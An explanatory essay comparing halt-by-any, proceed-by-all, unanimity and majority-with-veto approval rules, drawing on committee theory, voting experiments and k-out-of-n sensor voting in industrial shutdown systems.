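# Halt-by-any and proceed-by-all approval rules, and what happens under deadlock

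## Who can stop, who must agree, and what silence means

Many dangerous or costly actions need approval from more than one party. A drug maker needs a regulator's approval, a launch director needs several engineers to agree, a landowner who wants to change the use of a plot may need the consent of most neighbours, and an AI developer may submit a new model to several internal reviewers. Approval rules determine who can stop such an action, who must agree to it, and what happens if the parties disagree or a deadline passes without an answer.

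Under a *halt-by-any rule*, an action goes ahead unless at least one party objects, while under a *proceed-by-all rule* it goes ahead only if every party says yes. The two rules give the same result when every party answers yes or no. With three reviewers, for example, three yeses let the action proceed and a single no stops it. The results can differ only when somebody gives neither answer, because of illness, an unread message, a late reply or an abstention. The missing answer then counts as a yes under halt-by-any but as a no under proceed-by-all.

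NATO adopts some texts by a halt-by-any rule called the silence procedure, under which a text is agreed unless a member objects before a set hour. Parliaments do something similar when the chair asks whether anyone present objects to a routine motion, and members who are out of the room have no say. Silence is an awkward basis for a rule because a silent party may agree, may not have read the document, or may disagree but not want to be the one who holds everyone up. The silence procedure partly relies on that reluctance, since a state that objects alone risks isolation.

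Either rule can produce a *false approval*, which lets through an action that someone should have stopped, or a *false block*, which stops an action that should have gone ahead. Most arguments about approval rules are really about how many false blocks are worth accepting to avoid one false approval.

### The settings around the rule

Neither rule is complete on its own. Under halt-by-any with no deadline, nobody can act on silence, because a reviewer might still object later. A deadline has to pass first. *Tacit approval* is approval that follows because nobody objected or decided before a deadline. Proceed-by-all can work without a deadline, in the sense that the action waits, possibly forever. The length of the deadline also matters because it largely determines how much silence there is. If a longer window and a reminder get nearly everyone to answer, the choice between the two rules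 makes little difference.

The *default outcome* is what happens when the parties reach no valid decision. It takes effect in a *deadlock*, which is a tie, a standing disagreement or a missing approver that prevents a decision. A board may have a clear rule for absent members but none for a two-two split, in which case its members learn what their default is in the middle of a dispute. A party that prefers the default also has little reason to compromise, because it can get that outcome by waiting.

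A *tie-breaker* is a person or rule that settles an even split. Adding one can change the approval rule itself. If two reviewers must both agree and a third is added to settle their disagreements, the rule changes from unanimity to a majority of three, and neither of the original two can stop anything alone. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which a human and an AI system judge a case independently and a second human decides only if they differ. Across six datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to geopolitical forecasting, it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three humans and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But accuracy counts wrongly proceeding and wrongly stopping equally, and people usually set up a veto because they consider one of those mistakes worse than the other.

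An *escalation path* is the set route by which a dispute passes to a higher or different decision-maker. When one exists, an objection no longer ends the matter, and the objector's power is closer to a power of delay. The strength of that power depends on whether the action waits during the appeal. If it does, an objector who loses every appeal may still prevent the action, for example because a launch window has closed. Otherwise, the harm may happen before the objector wins.

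*Stop authority* is the right to halt an action, often work already under way, without first getting anyone's agreement. It needs a *restart rule*, which settles who must agree before the action resumes. One person can block the work indefinitely if whoever stopped it must also consent to its restart. A manager who can restart the work alone can override the stop within minutes.

Under *reverse consensus*, a measure takes effect unless everyone agrees to reject it, so a single supporter can pass it even if everyone else objects.

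### Three reviewers who do not always answer

An example shows how much the treatment of silence can matter. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each answers with probability 0.9. A reviewer who answers objects to a dangerous action with probability 0.8 and to a safe one with probability 0.1. For a dangerous action, each reviewer therefore explicitly approves with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, objects with probability 0.72, and does not answer with probability 0.10. For a safe action, these probabilities are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10.

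If silence counts as a no, the action needs an explicit yes from all three reviewers. If silence lets the action pass, it goes ahead as long as none of them objects. The probability that a reviewer does not object is 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28 when the action is dangerous and 0.81 + 0.10 = 0.91 when it is safe.

| Rule | Dangerous actions that pass | Safe actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Silence blocks (proceed-by-all) | 0.18³ = 0.6% | 0.81³ = 53% |
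| Silence lets pass (halt-by-any) | 0.28³ = 2.2% | 0.91³ = 75% |
| Either rule, everyone answers | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 0.9³ = 73% |

Letting silence pass nearly quadruples the false approvals and rescues 22 safe actions in every hundred. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the stakes and on how common danger is. Let B be the benefit of a safe action that goes ahead and H the harm of a dangerous one, count a blocked action as zero, and suppose that one action in ten is dangerous. For each action that comes up for review, a switch from "silence blocks" to "silence lets pass" gains

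0.9 × (0.7536 − 0.5314) × B = 0.1999 B

and loses

0.1 × (0.02195 − 0.00583) × H = 0.001612 H.

The gain is larger as long as H/B, the harm from a false approval divided by the benefit of a safe action, stays below 0.1999 / 0.001612, which is about 124. Above that ratio, silence should block.

The same arithmetic gives two more thresholds. Below a ratio of about 2.3, it would be better to let everything through without review. Above about 820, even the strict treatment of silence lets through too much danger for the activity to be worthwhile, so it is better to forbid the activity or find better reviewers. A press office and a chemical plant's operators can therefore both be right to adopt opposite rules about silence.

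The figure of 124 depends heavily on some of its assumptions. It is proportional to the odds that an action is safe, so it rises to about 1,360 if one action in a hundred is dangerous and falls to 14 if half are. It falls to 39 if reviewers catch 60% of dangerous actions instead of 80%, and to 32 if each reviewer answers only half the time.

The example also rests on the generous assumption that silence is uninformative. Hard cases take longer to review, and a reviewer with doubts may prefer to say nothing. If reviewers still answer 90% of the time on safe actions but only 70% of the time on dangerous ones, the break-even ratio drops to 24.

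The most fragile assumption is that reviewers fall silent independently. Suppose instead that the same public holiday or broken mailing list silences all three at once, one time in ten. If silence counts as approval, a tenth of all actions then go ahead with no review, and the break-even ratio falls from 124 to 9, which is the odds that an unreviewed action is safe. A rule that counts silence as approval would be safer if it also required at least one explicit yes. Reviewers' errors are rarely independent either, as Li and Hai (2026) found in 174,384 votes by 28 language models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. Shared errors weaken the protection that unanimity gives.

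### How many approvals to ask for

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the general form of this arithmetic for organisations that choose among good and bad projects. In their model an organisation has n members and accepts a project if at least k of them approve. If each member approves with probability p, the organisation accepts with probability

h(k, n) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

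where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. The probability p is higher for good projects than for bad ones, but members make mistakes about both. A *hierarchy*, in their sense, passes a project up a chain in which every level must approve, so k = n and the formula shrinks to pⁿ. A *polyarchy* accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it, so k = 1 and the probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

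When everyone answers, halt-by-any and proceed-by-all both accept an action only if every reviewer says yes, as in a hierarchy. Reverse consensus accepts it if any reviewer says yes, as in a polyarchy. With the three reviewers in the example, requiring three yeses lets through 0.8% of dangerous actions and 73% of safe ones. Requiring two lets through 10% and 97%, and requiring one lets through 49% and 99.9%. If one action in ten is dangerous, relaxing the rule from three yeses to two is worthwhile while H is below about 23 times B. Relaxing it from two to one is worthwhile only if H is below about 0.63 times B. Engineers who design plant shutdown systems choose among the same k-of-n rules.

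Sah and Stiglitz define β as the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones if the organisation accepted everything. The best k maximises h for good projects minus β times h for bad projects. A worse pool of projects calls for a larger k. So does a larger committee, but k should grow by less than the committee does. Adding a fourth and fifth reviewer under a unanimity rule raises k by one for each reviewer. With five reviewers who all answer, only 59% of safe actions pass, down from 73% with three, and an organisation could easily make this change without anyone deciding to be stricter.

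A hierarchy can stop at the first refusal, so it uses fewer evaluations than a committee in which everyone reviews everything. In the example, the hierarchy averages 2.7 evaluations for a safe action and 1.2 for a dangerous one, while the committee always uses three. The hierarchy takes longer, though, because its reviewers work one after another. Sah and Stiglitz find that the loss from delay is greatest in a hierarchy and smallest in a committee whose members work at the same time.

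Field evidence supports the central trade-off. *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance* (Csaszar, 2012) examined more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds and found that a higher consensus threshold led funds to buy fewer stocks, make fewer bad purchases, and miss more good ones. Unlike most people who approve rare and dangerous actions, stock pickers decide often and soon see prices move, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in other settings.

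The model assumes that each member's error rates are the same under every approval rule. Sah and Stiglitz show that this can hold even when members think strategically, provided that each receives a single yes-or-no signal and is more likely than not to approve a good project and to reject a bad one. Outside those conditions, a reviewer who knows that two colleagues can also stop the action might review it less carefully or object more freely. This is one reason to compare unanimity and veto in laboratory experiments.

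### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

Everyone in that model wants the same thing and differs only in judgment. In "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions," a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) assume that people want different things and ask which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing which side she will be on.

She faces two kinds of cost. *External costs* are those she expects to bear from other people's decisions that go against her. They are highest if any one person can act for the group. If any resident could order repairs to the road outside her own house at the town's expense, each would compare the full benefit with her small share of the cost, and the town would spend far too much on roads. External costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity because she can then block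 anything that would hurt her.

*Decision-making costs*, the time and effort of securing agreement, instead rise as more people must agree. If a rule needs 60 people out of 100, someone who asks too much for her vote can be replaced by someone who asks for less. If it needs all 100, nobody can be replaced, so each person can gain by holding out. These costs therefore climb steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

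Buchanan and Tullock conclude that no single threshold suits every kind of decision and that a bare majority has no special status. They expect people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could strip someone of property, and they give the example of zoning boards, which may need the consent of nearly all nearby owners before allowing a new use of a plot. Their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, adds that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. Side payments make that plausible, since the neighbours of a smoking factory could compensate its owners for fitting a device that cleans the smoke, and everyone could then agree.

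A veto can still do harm despite the zero at unanimity, because the harm appears in the other curve, the costs of deciding. Buchanan and Tullock include bargains that never happen in these costs, and they think the total likely approaches infinity in groups of substantial size. A false block is one of these costs. Rae, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, rejects the ideal more directly, arguing that people cannot escape exposure to the authority of others and that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. The choice of a default gives this some support, because somebody has to live with an outcome they did not agree to whether silence blocks a proposal or lets it pass.

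The account needs adjusting before it fits dangerous actions. Compensation can offset a party's losses, but it gives an engineer who believes that a valve will fail no reason to think the valve is sound. Ignorance of one's future role is also rarer here than in a town meeting, because a company that always applies and a regulator that always reviews know which side they will be on. Holding out is also easier under proceed-by-all, where silence blocks the action, than under halt-by-any, where a party has to object, usually by name, before the deadline.

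### When any one party can proceed, and when any one can stop

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia. Many other people could have done so but had not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the case to illustrate a problem that can arise even when everyone wants the common good. If any one of several people can take a step alone, the person with the most favourable opinion of it decides, and that opinion is usually too favourable. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates the prize at an auction wins it and overpays.

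In the model, N agents each estimate the value V of an initiative. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and each agent acts if her estimate is positive. If V is negative and p is the chance that one agent wrongly thinks it positive, the chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For example, if the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and V is −1, a single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. This happens even though the agents are unselfish and their estimates aren't biased towards optimism.

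Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which each agent in such situations should become less likely to act alone, until the group's bias disappears. Talking it over first may help. An agent can also assume that her estimate is the highest, judge the initiative's value on that assumption, and act only if her estimate exceeds a higher threshold. The paper's threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four when true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution. Agents can also defer to a majority vote, an existing institution, or even the tallest among them. Deferring to the tallest works surprisingly well in the model because it takes the decision away from the most enthusiastic agent.

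One objection is that much progress came from people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone actors who turned out well and forget the others. They add that past societies may have been so biased against acting alone that the unilateralist's curse did some good by offsetting that bias.

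A veto produces the same problem in reverse, and Bostrom and colleagues call such cases formally equivalent to the original. Their example is the Norse myth in which the god Baldr may leave the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. An initiative worth +1 that any of four people can stop therefore has only an even chance of surviving, though all four mean well, and each additional veto holder makes a mistaken block more likely.

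The equivalence covers only how often errors occur, not their consequences. Suppose all three reviewers in the earlier example answer, two approving and one objecting, when one action in ten is dangerous. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 9. The objection multiplies them by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each approval multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, giving odds of about 1 to 23, or a 4% chance that the action is dangerous. The lone objector is wrong 96% of the time in this case, but the group should still want her to stop the action if the harm would be more than about 23 times the benefit. If the ratio is lower, she should let the other two overrule her. Organisations that give everyone the power to stop an action should expect most lone objections to be mistaken. If managers treat each mistaken objection as a failure, reviewers will soon stop objecting.

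Stops also tend to be easier to undo than actions, provided the restart rule allows it. Suppose the applicant may resubmit a blocked action up to twice, each time to three new reviewers. If an action passes when all three reviewers approve it on any attempt, 98% of safe actions and 2.4% of dangerous ones get through, which is better on both counts than a single majority vote. This takes up to nine reviewers, and they have to judge afresh, because the same three people with the same file would mostly repeat their decisions. Resubmissions also need a limit, because nearly 8% of dangerous actions would be approved within ten attempts.

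## Unanimity and majority-with-veto in laboratory votes

When any refusal stops an action, a reviewer with a mild doubt must either block the action on weak evidence or approve it without anyone learning of her doubt. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue for adding a third voting option. Under *majority rule with veto power*, each member votes yes, no or veto, and a proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes.

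In one model, a group wants to adopt a reform only if it harms no member. The reform may be bad for everyone, or for one member for reasons of her own. Each member holds private evidence about whether it is bad for everyone. Simple majority voting pools this evidence well but lets the majority harm the one member, whereas unanimity protects her but pools the evidence badly. Everyone in the model casts a ballot, so it doesn't matter whether a missing ballot would block the reform or let it pass.

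### A committee of three

Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) gives an example in which three members vote on a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad for all of them. Each member has a private signal that is right two times in three. If the reform is good, the chance of three positive signals is 8/27, of exactly two 12/27, of one 6/27 and of none 1/27. If it is bad, these chances are reversed. Exactly two positive signals are therefore twice as likely if the reform is good, and members who could see all three signals would want to adopt the reform in that case.

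If everyone votes by her own signal under unanimity, a member with a negative signal blocks the reform even when both her colleagues have positive signals. But her vote matters only if both colleagues vote yes, which means that both saw positive signals. Two positive signals outweigh her negative one, so she should vote yes. If everyone with a negative signal reasons this way, though, the committee approves everything, and a colleague's yes vote is no longer evidence of a positive signal.

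In equilibrium, a member with a negative signal votes yes with a probability *a* that leaves her indifferent. Each colleague then votes yes with probability (2 + a)/3 if the reform is good and (1 + 2a)/3 if it is bad. Her own signal makes a bad reform twice as likely as a good one, so her two colleagues' yeses must exactly offset it:

((2 + a) / (1 + 2a))² = 2, which gives a ≈ 0.32.

Under unanimity, about a third of members with a negative signal vote yes anyway, and the rest block the reform by voting no. Under majority with veto, a member with a negative signal votes no without using her veto. Her vote matters when her colleagues are split, and in that case her own signal is the best guide she has.

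| Rule | Good reforms adopted | Bad reforms adopted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone follows her signal | 30% | 4% | 37% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 46% | 16% | 35% |
| Majority with veto | 74% | 26% | 26% |

Suppose instead that one member would lose even from a good reform. She vetoes it, and the reform fails, as it should by the group's own standard. The other members can vote as if there were no such member, because if there is one, their votes don't affect the outcome.

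### The theorem and its conditions

One rule is *Pareto superior* to another if no member expects to do worse under it and at least one expects to do better. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014), the working paper behind the article, proves that majority with veto is Pareto superior to unanimity for any odd number of members from three up. This holds even after members learn their own interests and signals, so nobody would have a selfish reason to oppose the switch.

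The exception is a negative signal so strong that it outweighs positive signals from everyone else. With n members, this happens if

Pr(negative | bad) / Pr(negative | good) > [Pr(positive | good) / Pr(positive | bad)]ⁿ⁻¹.

One doubt should then stop the reform, and the two rules do equally well.

Much of the proof relies on the fact that, with the extra ballot, members can still vote exactly as they would under unanimity or simple majority. The best result that members with a shared interest can reach together is therefore at least as good as under either rule. Since they all want the same thing, none of them gains by voting differently from the way that produces this result. Members whom the reform would harm veto it, as they would under unanimity.

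The result assumes that members vote at the same time without talking, that their signals are independent, and that adopting a bad reform harms them as much as rejecting a good one. It also concerns the better of two equilibria. If nobody casts a plain no, no member gains by being the first to do so, and the committee can keep voting as it would under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues consider this pattern unstable, because once a few members cast plain noes, others with negative signals want to do the same.

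### Nine people and a jar

*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) reports 48 sessions of 18 people each, run at the University of Bonn to find out whether real voters get stuck. A computer picked a blue or a red jar at random and showed each member of a group of nine one ball from it. The group then voted on the jar's colour, with blue standing for the reform and red for the status quo. Everyone earned 100 units if the group was right and 10 if it was wrong. Each session lasted 50 rounds, with new groups every round, and the main results come from the last 25.

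In the main setting, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour. In the other setting, the blue jar was 99% blue and the red jar only 30% red, so a single red ball made red the right choice.

| Rule | Wrong decisions, main setting (predicted) | Wrong decisions, one red ball decisive (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3% (34.0%) | 10.0% (6.3%) |
| Majority with veto | 12.7% (9.9%) | 13.3% (6.3%) |
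| Majority with veto, relabelled | 36.3% (9.9%) | 15.7% (6.3%) |
| Simple majority | 12.3% (9.9%) | 29.3% (24.2%) |

In the main setting, groups with the veto rule made a third as many mistakes as groups under unanimity. They did not get stuck and rarely used the veto. Members with a red ball vetoed 2.3% of the time, and 91% of the subjects never vetoed in the last 25 rounds. In the setting where one red ball was decisive, members who saw one vetoed 84% of the time. The difference in errors between unanimity and the veto rule there was small and not statistically significant.

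Under unanimity, members with a red ball blocked the reform 47% of the time, twice the predicted 23%. Among subjects, 31% always blocked when they saw a red ball and 41% never did. When five of the nine balls were blue, groups made the right choice only 4% of the time. Nearly all the mistakes were false blocks, which implies that about three-quarters of good reforms failed. Jury theorists have warned that strategic voting under unanimity also produces false approvals. In this game, 20% of bad reforms would pass in equilibrium, but the Bonn subjects blocked too often for that to happen.

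The relabelled version kept the same three ballots and counted them the same way, but called the mild ballot "abstain" instead of "red" and the veto "red" instead of "veto." Members with a red ball now vetoed 28% of the time, and even those with a blue ball did so 5% of the time. If members veto independently, a good reform has about a two-in-three chance of receiving at least one veto, compared with one in eleven under the original labels. Most of the rule's advantage disappeared because some people pressed the button that matched their ball, and no colleague could undo a veto. Where one red ball was decisive, the labels made no significant difference, since a member with a red ball ought to veto anyway.

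### When a false approval costs more

The laboratory payments, like the model, treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad. For dangerous actions, wrongly approving is worse than wrongly blocking. This matters in the committee of three, where majority with veto adopts more bad reforms than unanimity does. If a bad reform does more than twice as much harm as a good one does good, a single negative signal out of three is reason enough to stop, and the veto rule works only if members who would have voted no use their veto instead.

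The Bonn scores imply that majority with veto passed about 85% of good reforms and 11% of bad ones, while unanimity passed about 24% of good reforms and 1% of bad ones. If half of all reforms are bad and people vote the same way at higher stakes, unanimity would serve the group better when the harm of a bad reform is more than about six times the benefit of a good one.

A group can instead keep the three ballots and require more yeses. Bouton and colleagues note that the theorem also holds with higher thresholds. Suppose nine members with the Bonn signals vote honestly and a reform needs seven yeses. It then passes 46% of the time if it is good and 0.4% of the time if it is bad, both better than the laboratory results under unanimity. Each positive signal in excess of the negative ones multiplies the odds that a reform is good by 7/3. If good and bad reforms are equally likely beforehand,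 seven yeses is the right threshold when the harm from a bad reform is between about 13 and 69 times the benefit from a good one. One negative signal should outweigh eight positive ones only if the harm is more than about 377 times the benefit. If one reform in ten is bad, these ratios are nine times higher. Correlated errors of the kind Li and Hai found would lower them, because eight approvals that share one mistake provide little more evidence than one approval.

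Real reviewers also differ in what they know. If only one engineer has inspected a faulty valve, her evidence may outweigh eight approvals, and the rule depends on her to veto instead of voting no. In the Bonn setting where one red ball was decisive, about one in six members who saw a red ball failed to veto. Other members usually made up for it, since a red jar gave each group 2.7 red balls on average, but a lone specialist's colleagues would not have the evidence to do so.

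### Talk, blame and bargaining

Most approval boards talk before they vote, and discussion can achieve much of what the third ballot achieves. Members with a common interest can share their signals, agree on what the signals imply and vote together under any rule. Bouton and colleagues point out that even a member whom the reform would harm has no reason to lie about her evidence if she holds a veto, whereas under simple majority she would exaggerate her doubts. Honest discussion is harder to sustain when members differ enough about which mistake they fear more.

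Puca, Saral and Sepe (2022), in *The Value of Consensus*, had groups of five guess the contents of a box after an optional chat. When chat was free, simple majority did about as well as a rule that required all five to agree on either answer. A one-sided unanimity rule, under which any member could force the default answer, did slightly worse. When chat cost money, the one-sided rule came last by a clearer margin. This may be partly because the voting rule also governed the conversation, so under one-sided unanimity all five had to agree to start talking and any one could end it. Conversations lasted 16 seconds on average, so even a brief exchange can make the choice of rule less important. The experiment did not include majority with veto.

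People may also be more honest in committees than theory predicts. Breitmoser and Valasek (2023), in *Why Do Committees Work?*, found that members of three-person committees told the truth more often than their payoffs justified. They attribute this mainly to members who overreact to the evidence and so overestimate how much their own messages and votes matter.

Blame is a more serious problem for the theorem, which assumes that members care only about the outcome. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2013) explains excessive caution by modelling drug reviewers who lose esteem if they voted for a drug that turns out to kill some of its users. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017) tested a similar incentive on 186 people. Members earned 35 or 40 points if the committee chose correctly, plus 10 or 15 for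 voting red, whatever the outcome. Under majority rule, 20% to 26% of them behaved as free riders, who tended to tell colleagues that the evidence favoured blue and then vote red. Under unanimity, where blue could win only if every member gave up the reward for voting red, almost nobody behaved this way, and committees made better decisions.

Majority with veto allows the same free riding. A reviewer who thinks a drug is safe but fears blame can vote no and leave the approval to her colleagues. If enough reviewers do this, the drug fails without a veto, and no one can tell from the ordinary no votes what the reviewers believe. Under unanimity, no reviewer can leave the approval to others, because a drug is approved only if everyone votes for it.

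Penalties for vetoing have the opposite effect. The Bonn subjects could veto without penalty, but a reviewer who stops a launch may damage her career. She will then veto only if the harm she would suffer or feel responsible for outweighs that damage, and she can record her objection at less risk by voting an ordinary no. Several reviewers with the same serious concern may each wait for another to veto. Majority-with-veto would then let through actions that unanimity would have stopped, unless the organisation protects people who use the veto.

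Unanimity has another possible advantage when the applicant supplies the evidence. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) discusses a model in which a lobbyist must persuade a committee whose members have no private information. Under unanimity, the lobbyist has to satisfy the most demanding member, so every member learns more than under any rule that requires fewer yes votes. Giving every member a veto might keep this pressure on the lobbyist, but only if the most demanding member would use it.

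One member who vetoes too readily can undo the benefit of the third ballot. With the main Bonn signals, a member who vetoed at every red ball would single-handedly block 30% of good reforms. The theorem also gives no remedy for vetoes cast as bargaining moves. In the model, a member with private reasons to veto would really lose from the reform, whereas a state that blocks an acceptable decision to get something else has no reason to cast a milder ballot. Euronews' *Is the EU's own veto right a leverage tool?* (2026) describes the veto as a means of extracting concessions and cites a count by Michal Ovádek of University College London of 48 vetoes in the EU since 2011, 21 of them by Hungary.

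### Abstention as a third ballot

The EU already has a version of the third ballot in its foreign policy. Bouton and colleagues show that majority with veto is the same as unanimity with abstentions if the proposal also needs a minimum number of yes votes. Without that minimum, an abstention has the same effect as a yes, so a doubtful member has only two distinct choices. Most unanimous decisions in the EU have no such minimum, and neither do decisions by consensus in NATO.

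The Treaty of Amsterdam introduced *constructive abstention* in 1997. A state that abstains with a formal declaration need not apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the Union and must not obstruct it. The decision fails if the states abstaining this way make up at least a third of both the EU's members and its population. *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?* (Bouton, 2015) recommends extending the arrangement to the EU's other unanimous decisions and to bodies such as NATO.

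States have seldom used constructive abstention. Euronews (2026) lists two cases, Cyprus's abstention on the launch of the EU mission in Kosovo in 2008 and the abstentions of Ireland, Austria and Malta on lethal aid to Ukraine in 2022. Neither case came close to the third of the 27 member states needed to defeat a decision. The abstentions let governments with particular objections step aside, which is useful but is not the pooling of doubts that the theorem describes. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) concluded that the Cypriot abstention helped the mission to deploy but exposed divisions among the member states and further strained the mission's resources.

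The United Nations Security Council comes closer to the model. Its resolutions need nine yes votes and the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. The Council has treated a permanent member's abstention as concurring since 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain (Security Council Report, *The Veto*, 2015). A permanent member can therefore withhold its yes vote without vetoing the resolution.

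Both bodies call the mild ballot an abstention and the veto a no. Very similar labels nearly tripled the error rate in Bonn. Bouton and colleagues doubt that these labels would mislead experienced diplomats, but they warn committees with less experienced members to choose carefully which ballot looks like the natural way to disagree.

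## Voting rules built into shutdown systems and missile launch

Sensors often break without anyone noticing, though confusing labels and fear of blame don't affect them. Refineries, chemical plants and oil platforms depend on them for emergency shutdowns. A storage tank, for example, may have one system that controls how fast it fills and a separate one that closes a valve if the level gets too high. The separate system has sensors, a logic unit that counts their votes, and valves. If it has more than one sensor, its designers must decide how many have to signal a high level before the plant shuts down. Here, the action that needs approval is keeping the plant running.

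*Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, uses a valve to illustrate two ways a shutdown system can fail. If the valve jams open, the fault goes unnoticed until the valve needs to close. Engineers call this a *dangerous failure*, and it leads to a false approval. A *safe failure* is a false block, such as when the air line that holds the valve open breaks and the valve closes, stopping the plant unnecessarily.

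Under *one-out-of-two* voting, either of two sensors can stop the plant. Under *two-out-of-two*, both must signal a stop, so either one alone can keep the plant running, just as one supporter can carry a measure under reverse consensus. Under *two-out-of-three*, any two of three sensors can stop the plant.

### Missed and false shutdowns

Let λ be the rate at which a sensor develops dangerous failures, and T the time between the tests that reveal them. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* derives the standard approximations for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the system does not respond in an emergency.

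At time t after a test, the chance that a sensor with failure rate λ has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. Because an emergency may come at any time between tests, this chance is averaged over the test interval T, which gives λT/2 for a single sensor. One-out-of-two fails only if both sensors have failed, which has probability (λt)² at time t and averages (λT)²/3. Two-out-of-two fails if either sensor has failed, which doubles the single-sensor figure to λT. Two-out-of-three fails if any of the three pairs of sensors has failed, which gives 3 × (λT)²/3 = (λT)².

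Squaring the single-sensor average gives (λT)²/4 for one-out-of-two, which is too low because both sensors are most likely to be broken late in the interval, so their failures tend to overlap even if they are independent. Testing the sensors half an interval apart, with no extra tests, reduces the actual average to 5(λT)²/24.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives formulas for the rate of false shutdowns, where s is the rate at which each sensor makes false calls for a stop and R is the time it takes to repair one. Under one-out-of-two, a false call from either sensor shuts the plant down, so the rate is 2s. Under two-out-of-two, the first false call shuts the plant down only if the other sensor also makes one before the repair, which has probability sR, so the rate is 2s²R. Under two-out-of-three, the first false call comes at rate 3s and either of the other two sensors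 can make the second, so the rate is 6s²R.

The table assumes yearly tests, λ = 0.02 a year, s = 0.04 a year and repairs that take 72 hours.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand | Result | Rate of false shutdowns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT/2 | 1% | s | once in 25 years |
| One-out-of-two | (λT)²/3 | 0.013% | 2s | once in 12.5 years |
| Two-out-of-two | λT | 2% | 2s²R | once in 38,000 years |
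| Two-out-of-three | (λT)² | 0.04% | 6s²R | once in 13,000 years |

Compared with one-out-of-two, two-out-of-three misses three times as many emergencies but causes only a thousandth as many false shutdowns. The very small numbers depend on sensors failing independently. If one failure in ten affected all the sensors at once, two-out-of-three would miss 0.13% of emergencies and cause a false shutdown about once in 250 years.

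Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* counts the failures a k-out-of-n system can tolerate. The system still responds to an emergency after n − k dangerous failures, and it still avoids a false shutdown after k − 1 safe ones. These two numbers add up to n − 1 whatever k is. With two sensors, a designer can therefore guard against only one kind of failure. Adding a third sensor and requiring two votes for a shutdown lets the system tolerate one failure of either kind. Majority voting also works better for sensors than for the three reviewers considered earlier, because each reviewer missed a fifth of dangerous actions and a sensor misses about a hundredth.

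The right choice still depends on how much a missed emergency costs compared with a false shutdown. Suppose a real emergency comes once in ten years. One-out-of-two then causes 0.08 more false shutdowns a year than two-out-of-three and misses about 0.000027 fewer emergencies a year. Ignoring the price of the extra sensor, one-out-of-two is better only if a missed emergency costs more than about 3,000 times as much as a false shutdown. Replacing a single sensor with two-out-of-two makes sense only if a missed emergency costs less than 40 times as much, and Kenexis accordingly restricts two-out-of-two to systems with low safety requirements.

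These calculations leave out how people respond to false shutdowns. Ye warns that operators who lose trust in a shutdown system may bypass it, temporarily or for good. With the figures in the table, one-out-of-two becomes less safe than two-out-of-three if operators bypass it for more than about 2.3 hours a year. False shutdowns are also dangerous in themselves, because people can make mistakes while investigating them and restarting the plant, and stopping and starting stresses the equipment. The international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false shutdowns for each safety function. Ye finds that safety engineers often neglect this requirement, partly because the standard includes no formulas for the rate.

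### Why loss of power stops the plant

In a typical shutdown circuit, current flows while the plant runs, and a sensor signals a stop by opening a switch. For a one-out-of-two rule, engineers put two switches in series, so that either can break the circuit. For a two-out-of-two rule, they put the switches in parallel, so that both must open to break it. A power cut or a broken wire also stops the current, and the plant shuts down. Engineers call this *de-energize-to-trip* or *fail-safe* design.

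The wiring determines how the system treats a missing signal. When the plant runs only while both sensors' switches stay closed, one-out-of-two is a proceed-by-all rule. If a sensor instead had to send current to stop the plant, one-out-of-two would be a halt-by-any rule, and the system could not distinguish a sensor with a cut wire from one that had detected no problem.

That difference matters because a hidden fault lasts much longer than a visible one. With yearly tests, a hidden fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, while repairing a visible one takes 72 hours in the example. If the failures behind all the false calls stayed hidden instead, each sensor would fail dangerously 0.06 times a year instead of 0.02. A single sensor would then miss 3% of emergencies instead of 1%, and two-out-of-three would miss 0.36% instead of 0.04%. Fail-safe design avoids these extra misses but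 causes more false shutdowns.

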